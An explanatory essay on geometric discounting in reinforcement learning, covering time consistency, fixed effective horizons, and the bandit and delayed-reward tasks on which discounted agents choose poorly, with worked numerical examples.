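# Geometric discounting in reinforcement learning: consistent plans, a fixed horizon, and the bandits it fails to solve

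## Rewards over time, discounts and bandits: what the dispute is about

Geometric discounting is a rule for comparing rewards that arrive at different times. It gives a reward t steps away the weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 due in ten steps counts for about 0.35 now. Economists mostly call this rule exponential discounting. It is also the usual choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how agents can learn to act well from rewards.

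Defenders of geometric discounting value it because an agent that uses it never changes its plan merely because time has passed. Critics object that such an agent looks ahead by a fixed distance, however long it lives, and that in some simple gambling problems the best policy by this measure can end up choosing the worse option forever. The stable plans and the fixed look-ahead both arise because each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor γ, today and a thousand steps from now. The relative weights of two future rewards therefore stay the same as the agent approaches them, so it has no reason to change its plan. The share of the weight that falls within the next ten steps also stays the same, so the look-ahead never lengthens.

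### Why not simply add up the rewards?

At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, which for simplicity lies between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. In the general setup, what happens next may depend on the whole history, but much of the field works with a narrower kind of environment, the Markov decision process, in which it depends only on the latest observation and the next action.

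Total reward is the obvious measure of success, and it works when an agent will act for a known number of steps m, but not when the end is unknown. If they run forever, an agent that earns 1 at every step and an agent that earns 1 at every hundredth step both accumulate infinite reward, so their totals can't be used to rank them. Choosing a finite m means guessing how long the agent will run, and *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) points out that people often decide this by watching how well the system does.

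Letting m grow without limit causes a different problem, because a plain sum gives early and late rewards equal weight. In Hutter's example, an agent earns nothing until it first chooses a certain action. If it does so at step k, it receives a single reward of (k−1)/k, which is one half at step 2 and nine tenths at step 10. An agent with m steps to live should wait until step m. As m grows, the best step to act comes later, and the limiting policy is to wait forever and earn nothing.

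Discounting removes both problems. At step k the discounted sum is r_k + γr_(k+1) + γ²r_(k+2) + …, where r_i is the reward at step i. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), so the sum is always finite. Delaying a reward also reduces its weight, so in Hutter's example an agent with γ = 0.9 that starts at step 1 does best to act at step 4.

Multiplying the discounted sum by 1−γ gives the normalised value:

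V_k = (1−γ) Σ γ^(i−k) r_i, summed over all steps i from k onwards.

This is a weighted average of the rewards to come, so it lies between 0 and 1, as the rewards do. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and then 0 forever. The discounted sum is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81, and the normalised value is 0.181. If the rewards instead keep alternating forever, the sum is 5.26 and the normalised value is 0.526. One step later, when the next reward is 0, the value is 0.474, and it keeps alternating between these two numbers. The average reward, which is the long-run mean per step with no discount, is always one half. Multiplying by 1−γ doesn't change which policy is best, because it scales every policy's value by the same factor.

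### Sliding and age-based discounts

Nothing forces the weights to be powers of a single number. Let γ_k, with a subscript, stand for the weight of the reward at step k, and let Γ_k = γ_k + γ_(k+1) + … be the weight that remains from step k onwards. As long as the weights have a finite sum, the normalised value at step k is

V_k = (γ_k r_k + γ_(k+1) r_(k+1) + …) / Γ_k.

Setting γ_k = γ^k gives the geometric formula, because then Γ_k = γ^k/(1−γ). Setting γ_k = 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards gives the plain average of the rewards over the rest of a known lifespan.

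This notation fixes one weight to each date. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, start from something looser and let the agent use a different list of weights at every age. Two special cases matter for the dispute. Under a sliding discount the weight of a reward depends only on how far off it is, so the whole list moves along with the agent. Under an age-based discount the weight belongs to the date: the reward at step 50 has the same weight whether the agent is choosing at step 1 or at step 49. (The name fits because the weights that still lie ahead depend on how old the agent is.)

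The table compares three discounts by how much a reward at step 11 counts relative to an equal reward at step 10. Economists often use hyperbolic discounting to model human impatience.

| Discount | Weight at step k of a reward at step t | Kind | Relative weight, seen from step 1 | Relative weight, seen from step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + t − k) | sliding | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t + 1)) | age-based | 0.83 | 0.83 |
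| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 0.9^(t−k) | both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When the hyperbolic agent can choose between a reward of 0.8 at step 10 and a reward of 1 at step 11, it plans at step 1 to wait for the larger reward, but at step 10 it takes the smaller one. The other two agents follow their original plans. A discount is time-consistent if, in every environment, the plan that is best now is still best at every later step it reaches. Geometric discounting is the only sliding discount with this property.

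Geometric discounting appears as "both" in the table because an agent at step k ranks policies the same way whether it uses the dated weights γ^t or the sliding weights γ^(t−k). Since γ^t equals γ^k times γ^(t−k), the two sets of weights differ only by the factor γ^k, which is the same for every reward still to come and so doesn't affect the ranking.

With the quadratic discount, the agent also looks further ahead as time passes. The next reward has half of the remaining weight at step 1, but only one eleventh at step 10. For the geometric agent with γ = 0.9, the next reward always has one tenth.

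### Bandits and the Bayes-optimal policy

A bandit is one of the simplest environments in which there is anything to learn. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. The player has several arms to choose from, pulls one at each step and collects a payoff drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution. The player observes nothing else, and learns about an arm only by pulling it.

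Suppose there are two arms. The player knows that the left arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The right arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and before the first pull the player considers these two cases equally likely. The prior is the set of probabilities the player assigns to the possible environments before seeing any evidence.

Now the player tries the right arm and gets nothing. A bad arm pays nothing four times as often as a good one, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the arm is good falls from one half to one fifth. Under these revised probabilities, called the posterior, the expected payoff of another pull on the right is 0.32, well below the 0.5 on the left. Another pull may still be worthwhile, because a good right arm would pay an average of 0.8 per pull for the rest of the game. A win would bring the probability that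 the arm is good back to one half, and a second win would raise it to four fifths.

The Bayes-optimal policy settles this trade-off exactly. It is the policy with the highest expected discounted reward given the prior, with the expectation taken over every possible outcome and the player's response to each. In the general theory, the prior gives each candidate environment a weight. Averaging the candidates' predictions with these weights gives a single mixture environment, and the Bayes-optimal policy is the best policy for that mixture.

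The value of a trial depends on the discount, which sets how much the future counts. If the player goes back to the left arm, the rewards there give no information about the right one, so the posterior stays at one fifth. A geometric discount weights future rewards the same way at every step, so the calculation that favoured the left arm gives the same result at every later step, and the player never finds out whether the right arm is good. According to Hutter, who credits Berry and Fristedt and also Kumar and Varaiya, the Bayes-optimal policy can get stuck on the worse arm in this way for every γ below 1.

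### Two terms: self-optimising and myopic

The usual standard for calling this a failure is that a policy should be self-optimising. The term comes from adaptive control, the engineering of controllers for systems whose behaviour is only partly known. It means roughly that the average cost converges to the lowest long-run average cost for the true system. Hutter's 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* took the term from Kumar and Varaiya's 1986 textbook on stochastic systems and gave it two versions. One concerns the average reward over a lifespan m, as m grows.

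The other version, which is the relevant one for discounted agents, concerns the normalised value of the future from step k, as k grows. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, whichever of them is the true one, the gap between its normalised value and that of the best policy for that environment converges to zero. The values themselves may keep changing, as they do with the alternating rewards above.

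A player who has settled on the left arm when the right arm is good has a normalised value of 0.5, compared with 0.8 for a player who knew the right arm was good. The gap is 0.3 at every later step, so the policy is not self-optimising. However, the standard is lenient in that it ignores the past, so a policy may waste its first million steps and still meet it.

People use "myopic" in two ways. In work on bandits, a myopic player pulls whichever arm has the highest expected payoff on the next pull, ignoring what it might learn from the pull. This is the case γ = 0. In arguments about discounting, the word refers to how far ahead an agent looks. Lattimore and Hutter use it this way when they write of people becoming less myopic as they grow older, and so does *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (2021), which criticizes the discounted setting for a "myopic bias".

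From here on, "myopic" refers to how far ahead an agent looks, as measured by its effective horizon. This is the number of steps it takes for the remaining discount weight to fall to half or less. For γ = 0.95 it is 14 steps, whatever the agent's age. An agent is myopic if its effective horizon never grows, so the Bayes-optimal player with γ = 0.95 is myopic even though it will give up some payoff now for information.

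### Who holds which view

In economics, the geometric form goes back to a 1937 paper by Paul Samuelson and has long been standard, but its popularity is weak evidence in its favour. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) argues that the form follows neither from rationality nor from observed behaviour, and that it appealed because it was tractable. The paper also quotes Samuelson on the "arbitrariness" of his own assumptions.

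Reinforcement learning adopted the same convention, and most of its practice still relies on it. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals mainly with discounted problems and problems that end after a fixed number of steps, and covers average reward only in a short note on other formulations. Consistency is a large part of the convention's appeal. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) calls exponential discounting the only temporally consistent form. This is true of sliding discounts but not of discounts in general, as the quadratic row of the table shows.

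Hutter and others who work on the theory of general agents want an agent that has to learn its environment to eventually do as well as one that knew it from the start. A fixed horizon is an obstacle to this, so they propose an age-based discount, which keeps plans consistent while the horizon grows.

A third group would maximise average reward instead of discounting in continuing tasks, which have no natural end. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) make the case most sharply in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. Their main objection, which is unrelated to bandits, is that discounted value compares policies state by state, and one policy may be better in some states and worse in others. When the problem is so large that the agent can represent only some of the possible policies, there may be no best one among them. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for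 Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats the practical side of this objection, calling discounted formulations "often ill-suited for continuing tasks". The drawback of average reward is that it treats all times alike. As *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) explains, initial conditions matter under discounting but are transient under average reward.

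Defenders can also accept the bandit result and deny that it is a defect. If the player really does value the near future that much more than the distant future, further trials of the right arm may not be worth the reward given up, and stopping is the correct decision even when the arm turns out to have been good. This reply is much weaker if nobody holds that preference and γ is used only to keep the sum finite.

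## The case for geometric discounting: plans that do not change

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. But if they can choose again on the thirtieth day, they take the $100 immediately rather than wait another day for $110. They have learned nothing new, and the only change is that both payments are closer. The main argument for geometric discounting is that it rules out reversals of this kind.

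A hyperbolic discount produces the reversal. Suppose a payment due in t days has the weight 1/(1 + 0.2t):

| Days until the $100 is due | Value of the $100 | Value of $110 one day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 91.7 |

For 25 days the person intends to wait for the larger sum. Five days before the first payment, the person values the two sums equally, and after that prefers the smaller one.

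With geometric weights, the comparison at the start is between 100γ^30 and 110γ^31. Dividing both by γ^30 leaves 100 against 110γ, which is also the comparison on the day itself. A person therefore makes the same choice at both times, waiting if γ is above 10/11 (about 0.91) and taking the $100 if it is below.

### Strotz and the harmony case

Economists used geometric weights before anyone had worked out this argument. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, believed he was the first to analyse the problem, though he credited Samuelson's 1937 paper with alluding to it.

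Strotz's consumer has a fixed stock of goods to use up over some period and weights utility a time t away by λ(t). In the best plan, the weight times the utility of a little extra consumption is the same at every date, since otherwise the consumer could gain by moving some consumption from one date to another. If the consumer plans again at a later date τ, the weight on date t becomes λ(t−τ), and the old plan is still best only if the new weights on the remaining dates are proportional to the old ones. For this to hold at every τ, λ must change at a constant percentage rate, so λ(t) = k^t for some constant k. Strotz called this the "harmony case". In his example, someone dividing consumption between 1957 and 1958 makes the same decision in 1956 as in 1957, because the relative importance of the two years hasn't changed.

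He also separated two reasons for caring about a date. He might look forward to champagne on September 26 because the day is near, or because it is his birthday. Only the first reason can make him change his plan, because the day gets nearer as time passes but his birthday stays on the same date.

Strotz supposed that most people are born giving too much weight to the immediate future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if their weights were geometric. People who know they will be tempted can also bind themselves in advance. His examples were Christmas savings clubs and his own decision to spread his nine-month salary over twelve months. They can also choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. An agent designed with geometric weights needs neither strategy.

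### Koopmans and stationarity

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) started from a few simple postulates about preferences instead of from a formula. He showed that they imply impatience, at least for broad classes of consumption programmes over an infinite future. The most important postulate here is stationarity. If two programmes begin with the same consumption, removing that first period and moving everything else one period earlier must leave the preference between them unchanged. So a person who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days must also, today, prefer $110 tomorrow to $100 today.

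It takes only a few steps to get from here to geometric weights. Under Koopmans's other conditions, the value of a programme is a sum with one term for each period. By stationarity, the terms for periods 2, 3, 4 and so on must rank programmes in the same way as the terms for periods 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is possible only if each term is the previous one multiplied by a constant, which is the discount factor. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a full proof that stationarity and a short list of other conditions are equivalent to geometric discounting. They also repair Koopmans's original analysis, which never stated exactly which programmes it covered and unexpectedly forced utility to be bounded. (Bounded utility is no restriction in this setting, since rewards lie between 0 and 1.)

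However, stationarity concerns only the preferences a person holds at one moment, and those preferences can still change later. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, distinguish stationarity from time consistency and from a third property, time invariance. Preferences are time-invariant if the person ranks future programmes the same way at every date, counting time from that date. This corresponds to a sliding discount.

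| Discount | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, fixed γ | yes | yes | yes |
| Hyperbolic, sliding | no | yes | no |
| Quadratic, age-based | no | no | yes |
| Geometric, with γ rising as the agent ages | yes | no | no |

No row has exactly two "yes" entries, and Halevy (2015) proves in *Time Consistency* that none could, because any two of the properties imply the third. Suppose a person is time-invariant and time-consistent, and prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Because the person is time-consistent, they will still prefer $110 tomorrow to $100 now when day 30 arrives. Because they are also time-invariant, they must prefer $110 tomorrow to $100 now today as well, as stationarity requires. The proofs for the other two pairs are similarly short.

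Gradually raising γ to lengthen a short horizon can make an agent's plans inconsistent, as in the last row of the table. An agent with γ = 0.9 prefers $100 in 30 days to $110 in 31, because the extra day reduces the value of the $110 to 110 × 0.9 = $99. If γ has risen to 0.95 by day 30, the $110 is worth $104.50 and the agent prefers to wait. Hutter notes that there is no consistent way to adapt γ with age.

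Koopmans's result therefore supports geometric discounting only if there is some reason to accept stationarity. The essay *Time consistency and stationarity* finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency and none in stationarity. It describes a person whose preferences about wine violate stationarity, although they and their later self agree on whether to have wine on day 10. Similarly, in Strotz's birthday champagne example, someone who wants champagne on the 26th and not on the 25th isn't in conflict with their future self.

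People can also have either of the two properties without the other. Halevy had students choose between $10 or $100 on one date and a slightly different sum a week later. They made this choice for payments starting immediately and for payments starting in four weeks, then faced the second choice again four weeks later. His analysis covers 117 students in this experiment and 59 in a second version with a five-week gap. More than half were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of these made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences, so a hyperbolic discount can't explain why they changed their minds.

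### Which discounts are consistent?

Strotz's question has a complete answer for agents that act in steps. Let w_k(t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a discount is time-consistent if and only if, for every k, there is a positive constant α_k such that

w_k(t) = α_k w_1(t) for all t ≥ k.

In other words, the weights at every age are the original weights multiplied by a constant.

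One direction of the proof is easy. If every weight at step k is α_k times what it was at step 1, then the value of every policy from step k on is also multiplied by α_k, so the best policy remains the best.

For the other direction, suppose that all weights are positive and the condition fails. Then there are two dates, both still ahead at step k, whose relative weight has changed since step 1. At step 1, a reward at the later date counts a times as much as an equal reward at the earlier date, and at step k it counts b times as much. Let x be a number between a and b, and suppose the agent must choose at step k between a reward of x at the earlier date and a reward of 1 at the later one. (If x is above 1, both rewards can be scaled down.) The agent prefers the later reward whenever its relative weight is greater than x. This is true at only one of the two steps, so the agent changes its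 plan. For the hyperbolic discount in the previous section, a was 0.91 and b was 0.50, and x = 0.8 produced the reversal. Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses rewards between which the agent is indifferent at step 1, but the idea is the same.

Strotz's result now follows in a few lines. Under a sliding discount, w_k(t) = s(t−k) for some list of numbers s(0), s(1), s(2) and so on. Apply the theorem at step 2:

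s(t−2) = α_2 s(t−1) for all t ≥ 2.

Each number in the list is therefore the previous one divided by α_2. If we write γ for 1/α_2, then s(n) = s(0)γ^n, which is geometric discounting. The weights have a finite sum only if γ is below 1.

If the discount does not have to be sliding, the theorem allows any list of weights, provided that the agent fixes the weight of each date once and keeps to it. A plain sum of rewards up to a known final step is consistent, and so is the quadratic discount. Consistency alone therefore does not favor geometric weights over these, and a defender also needs a reason to want a sliding discount.

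Millner and Heal observe that an agent whose preferences are consistent but not time-invariant acts as if time had a fixed starting point. An agent with an age-based discount must keep track of its age, and two otherwise identical agents in the same situation may act differently because one started earlier. This dependence on when the agent started seems hard to justify, and a geometric discount removes it.

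But a sliding discount isn't always the natural choice, even when every member of a group discounts geometrically. Millner and Heal consider a group whose members have different discount factors and whose preferences are a weighted sum of its members' preferences. If more than one member has any influence, the group can be time-consistent or time-invariant, but not both. To keep to its plans, it must give more and more weight to its patient members. For example, if two members with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 start with equal weight, the patient one must have about 95% of the weight after five steps.

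### The agent that always waits

Reversing a choice between $100 and $110 costs at most $10, but Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an inconsistent agent ends up with nothing. At each step the agent can either wait or collect a reward, after which it never gets another. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on, growing but never reaching 1.

One agent counts the rewards at the current step and the next one equally, and ignores all later rewards. At step 1 it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits, planning to collect the 2/3. At step 2 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it waits again. The same thing happens at every step, so the agent never collects anything.

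For a geometric agent with γ = 0.9, the values at step 1 are:

| Steps waited | Reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.608 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0.583 |

This agent plans to wait two steps. At step 3 it compares 0.75 now with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for waiting once more, so it collects the 0.75 as planned.

One limit on what this example proves is that its environment is unusual. Programs for chess and similar games commonly search to a fixed depth, which also makes them inconsistent in principle. Lattimore and Hutter write that this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely in practice, and they presume this is because few games have rewards that keep growing in this way.

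The second is that the agent doesn't know it will change its mind. If it did, it could treat its later selves as other players in a game and choose its best reply to what they will do. Lattimore and Hutter prove that there is always a policy that no later self wants to depart from. The waiting example has two such policies. The agent collects at odd steps under one and at even steps under the other, so it earns 1/2 or 2/3 instead of nothing.

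Foresight doesn't prevent all of the loss, though. In another of their examples, an agent at step 1 gives the first three steps the weights 2, 1 and 2. It can take a reward of 4 at once, which is worth 8, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can choose at step 2 between 3 followed by nothing and 1 followed by 3. The best plan is to continue and then choose the second option, for a value of 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. But at step 2 its weights for steps 2 and 3 will be 3 and 1, so it will take the 3, and the total by its original weights will be only 5. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 at once, for a value of 8. Lattimore and Hutter also point out that there may be several policies that anticipate later choices in this way, with different values, and that the theory doesn't determine which one the agent's successive selves will follow. They count this as another reason to use a consistent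 discount.

### Small inconsistencies

Computers round numbers and search only to a limited depth, so even an agent with geometric weights is only approximately consistent. Lattimore and Hutter's continuity theorem shows that very small departures from consistency can't lead to endless waiting. If they could, the case for consistency would have little practical value.

Let D(j, k) be the total difference between the weights used at steps j and k, added up over all dates from the later of the two steps onwards. Measure the agent's loss by the weights it had at step 1, as the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of what it actually does. Then for any ε above zero,

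loss ≤ ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t−1, t),

where t is the first step from which the best policy expects to earn no more than ε in value. If the weights hardly change from one step to the next, the loss is small.

For example, if γ = 0.9 and the agent ignores everything beyond the next 50 rewards, the bound is about 1% of the highest value the agent could obtain. If the agent counts only the next two rewards, the bound exceeds that highest value and so guarantees nothing.

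The bound can't be improved by much. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the weights used at any two steps differ by the same small amount δ, and the agent loses almost δ for every step up to t. Small inconsistencies therefore cause little loss only if their sum over the agent's planning period is small.

### One equation for every step

Geometric weights also make good policies much easier to compute. In a Markov decision process whose rules are known, the best discounted sum v(s) that an agent can expect from a state s satisfies the Bellman equation:

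v(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Because γ is the same at every step, one equation per state accounts for all of the agent's future rewards.

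Suppose a machine is either working or broken. When it works, the agent can run it hard, which earns a reward of 1 but breaks it, or gently, which earns 0.6 and keeps it working. A broken machine earns nothing for one step and then works again. With γ = 0.9, always running it gently is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, so a broken machine is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Running it hard once and gently from then on is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 5.86, so always running it gently is best.

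In larger problems, the agent can find the values by repeated substitution. It starts with any guess for v, puts it into the right-hand side, and uses the result as its next guess. If two guesses differ by at most c in every state, then after one round they differ by at most γc, because the guesses enter the formula only as averages multiplied by γ, and taking the maximum can't increase the difference. Such an operation is called a contraction, and it guarantees that the equation has exactly one bounded solution and that the guesses converge to it from any starting point. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a first guess of zero is wrong by at most 10, and after 100 rounds the error is below 0.0003.

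The equation is the same at every step, so the best action depends only on the current state. The agent can therefore store its policy as a list with one action for each state. Such a policy is called stationary, but the word has a different meaning in Koopmans's axiom.

With an age-based discount, the agent needs a separate equation for every step as well as every state, because the factor that multiplies the next step's normalised value changes with the step. For the quadratic discount, this factor is 1/2 at step 1 and 10/11 at step 10, and it keeps rising towards 1. An agent that uses this discount and starts with a working machine does best to run it hard at steps 1 and 3, and gently from step 5 onwards. This plan is consistent, but a list with one action for each state can't express it.

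### A consistent plan can still be a bad one

A geometric agent with γ = 0.5 values running the machine gently at 1.2 and running it hard whenever it works at 1.33, so it runs the machine hard and breaks it every other step. It earns an average of 0.5 per step, although gentle running would earn 0.6, and it never changes its plan.

The theorems above don't count against this agent. Consistency requires an agent's decisions at different times to agree, and this agent's do. Its plan is a mistake by the standard of average reward, but it is the best plan available by the agent's own discounted value. Hutter makes the same distinction when he writes that a fixed effective horizon doesn't cause inconsistent policies but can still lead to suboptimal behaviour.

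An agent with consistent plans can still respond to what it learns. A bandit player who switches arms after a run of losses may be following the original plan, which already covered that case. That plan may also include giving up on an arm for good. If so, a player with a consistent discount will follow the plan and still agree with it at every later step, even if the abandoned arm was better.

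## The case against a fixed horizon: every discount factor has a task it gets wrong

A geometric agent's effective horizon follows directly from γ. Of the weight γ^k/(1−γ) that remains at step k, γ^(k+h)/(1−γ) lies at least h steps away. This is a share of γ^h, because the agent's age k cancels out. Setting the share to one half gives

h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ).

For γ = 0.95 this is 13.5, which rounds up to the 14 steps given earlier. (The introduction to Hutter's paper prints the horizon as ln(1/γ), but the table in the same paper has the right formula.)

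One half is an arbitrary choice. Leike defines an effective horizon for any fraction ε as the smallest number of steps after which at most that fraction of the weight remains. For a geometric discount, this is ln(1/ε)/ln(1/γ), rounded up. Another common measure of the horizon is the sum of the weights, 1/(1−γ), which is also the expected lifespan of an agent that survives each step with probability γ. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter considers geometric discounting appropriate for such an agent but objects that it introduces an arbitrary time scale.

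| γ | Steps until half the weight is left | 1/(1−γ) | Steps until a tenth is left | Steps until a hundredth is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 | 20 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Hutter writes that an agent with γ = 0.95 can't or won't plan further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. This is a fair description when rewards arrive at a steady rate. But about a tenth of the total discount weight falls on rewards more than 45 steps away, and those rewards can still determine the agent's choice if the nearer ones are small or equal across the options.

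### Waiting for a better income

Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 0.1 at every step forever and no reward for n steps followed by a reward of 1 at every step forever. The first option has a normalised value of 0.1. The second has a normalised value of γ^n, the share of the total discount weight that falls after the first n steps. The agent therefore chooses the second option only if γ^n is greater than 0.1.

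With γ = 0.95, the agent accepts a wait of 44 steps, worth 0.105, but refuses a wait of 45, worth 0.099. With γ = 0.99 it refuses a wait of 230 steps, and with γ = 0.999 a wait of 2,302. Each time it refuses, it earns a tenth of the average reward it could have had. For the 45-step wait, the total reward from waiting matches that of the steady option after 50 steps, and after 1,000 steps it is 955 compared with 100.

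The agent has all of this information in advance, so neither more information nor more time to decide would help. If the offer stays open, the agent compares the same two numbers at every step and makes the same choice. It is also fully consistent. If someone put the agent one step into the wait, it would finish, because only 44 steps would remain, but it never takes that first step itself.

The same problem arises for any steady payoff a between 0 and 1, not just 0.1. The agent refuses every wait longer than ln(1/a)/ln(1/γ) steps. This is Leike's formula for the effective horizon with a in place of ε, so the effective horizon is roughly the longest time an agent will go without income in order to double its income forever. With γ = 0.95, the agent won't wait even three steps for a permanent rise from 0.9 to 1. It also won't wait 90 steps for a rise from 0.01 to 1, so it can lose almost everything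 on offer.

Other authors have found the same problem in less artificial settings. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) describes an agent that can repeat either a printer loop or a mail loop. The mail loop has twice the average reward, but the agent chooses the printer loop whenever γ is below about 0.803. Schneckenreither credits Schwartz, who proposed an early average-reward learning method, with showing that discounting can fail in this way for γ arbitrarily close to 1.

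*Delayed Geometric Discounts* (2022) has an example in which the better reward is far away and only slightly larger. A corridor of 2,000 states has a reward of 0.9 at one end, a reward of 1 at the other and a penalty in the middle. With a low γ, the agent heads for whichever end is on its side of the penalty, so it reaches the better reward from only about half of the states. Even without the penalty, an agent next to the 0.9 would head for the other end only if γ^2000 were above 0.9, which requires a γ above about 0.99995.

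### Which comes first, the task or the discount factor?

For every γ below 1, some delay n makes the agent choose wrongly, but for any given n, the agent chooses correctly if γ is above the nth root of 0.1. An agent with γ = 0.9998, for example, will wait 10,000 steps but not 11,512.

The construction therefore rules out a single γ that solves all of these tasks, but not a different γ for each one. (Blackwell's theorem says that a suitable γ exists for every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions.) The limitation is serious if the designer has to choose γ before knowing the task. Naik and colleagues point out that the critical value depends on how long actions take to affect rewards, which is not known beforehand. An engineer who builds a controller for one familiar machine can often make a good guess, but the theory of general agents concerns a single agent that must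 cope with any environment in a large class.

Some tasks can't be solved with any γ, although such tasks need infinitely many states. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an agent that can take s² days of holiday after working for s days in a row. Hutter uses the example to show what goes wrong with an infinite horizon, but finite horizons fail on it too. Suppose a holiday is worth 1 a day and work is worth 0. An agent that always works for s days has an average reward of s/(s + 1), so longer stretches of work are better. With γ = 0.95, the agent maximizes its discounted reward by working five days at a time, for an average of 0.83. With γ = 0.99, it works eleven days at a time and averages 0.92. If an agent made each stretch of work one day longer than the last, its average would approach 1. No geometric agent does this, because it faces the same choice with the same weights after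 every holiday.

### The same choice in experiments

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested an agent on a version of the delayed-payoff task for 200 steps. At each step, the agent could collect a reward of 4 or move along a chain that gave a reward of 1,000 after six moves. The agent had a perfect model of the environment, so only its discount and its planning could cause it to fail.

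| γ | Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | always collects 4 | 792 |
| 0.5 | switches erratically between the two | not reported |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | always goes for 1,000 | 33,000 |

The impatient agents earned about 2% of the available reward. Lamont and colleagues also checked whether each action matched the plan the agent had made one step earlier, and found no mismatch at any γ, whether the agent earned 792 or 33,000.

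The erratic behaviour at γ = 0.5 has a different cause. Lamont and colleagues attribute the agent's switching to errors in its search, which sampled possible futures. The arithmetic supports this explanation. At γ = 0.5, collecting 4 forever is worth 8, while a single payment of 1,000 six steps away is worth more than 15, so an agent that calculated exactly would have consistently pursued the 1,000.

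*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) tests agents that must gather information before they act. It compares a planner whose objective is reward alone with one whose objective also includes reducing uncertainty. The second planner normally does better on two tasks that call for several observations, a bandit task and a diagnosis task. With γ = 0.9 this advantage disappeared, and both planners made about two observations on the bandit task and about six on the diagnosis task. With γ = 0.99, the second planner's success rate was higher by 22 percentage points on the bandit task and 7 on the diagnosis task. On a third task, which had only one kind of observation, both planners succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ.

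This fits the idea that a horizon hurts performance only when the task needs a longer one. But the experiment used only four values of γ, so it shows only that the change happens somewhere between 0.95 and 0.99 on these tasks.

### Tic-tac-toe and chess

As an example of the general claim, Hutter writes that an effective horizon of 5 is sufficient for tic-tac-toe but definitely insufficient for chess. Whether this is right depends on what kind of horizon the agent has.

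The objection to a fixed horizon is right for a program that searches to a fixed depth and ignores everything beyond it. A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares, so neither player makes more than five moves, and a program that looks five of its own moves ahead can search every game to its end. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an agent that knows it faces a perfect opponent plays perfectly if its horizon is at least as long as the game. Chess games usually last much longer than five moves. If one line of play wins on the sixth move and another loses, a program that ignores everything after the fifth rates them equally. Chess programs reduce this problem by estimating how good the position is where the search stops.

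A geometric discount has no such stopping point. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, with no rewards before the end of the game. An agent with γ = 0.87 has an effective horizon of 5. A win 60 moves away has a discounted value of only about 0.0002, but that is still more than the value of a draw, which is 0, or a loss, which is negative. An agent that calculates exactly will therefore choose a winning line over a draw or a loss however long the win takes, and this holds for any γ above 0. Discounting only makes the agent prefer quick wins to slow ones and slow losses to quick ones, which does no harm if the only aim is to win.

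In chess tournaments, a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. With this scoring, an agent with γ = 0.87 prefers a draw now to a certain win five or more moves away, because 0.87^5 is just below one half. Hutter's remark is then correct even for an agent that calculates exactly. The draw is a near reward that competes with a distant one, like the steady income in the delayed-payoff task.

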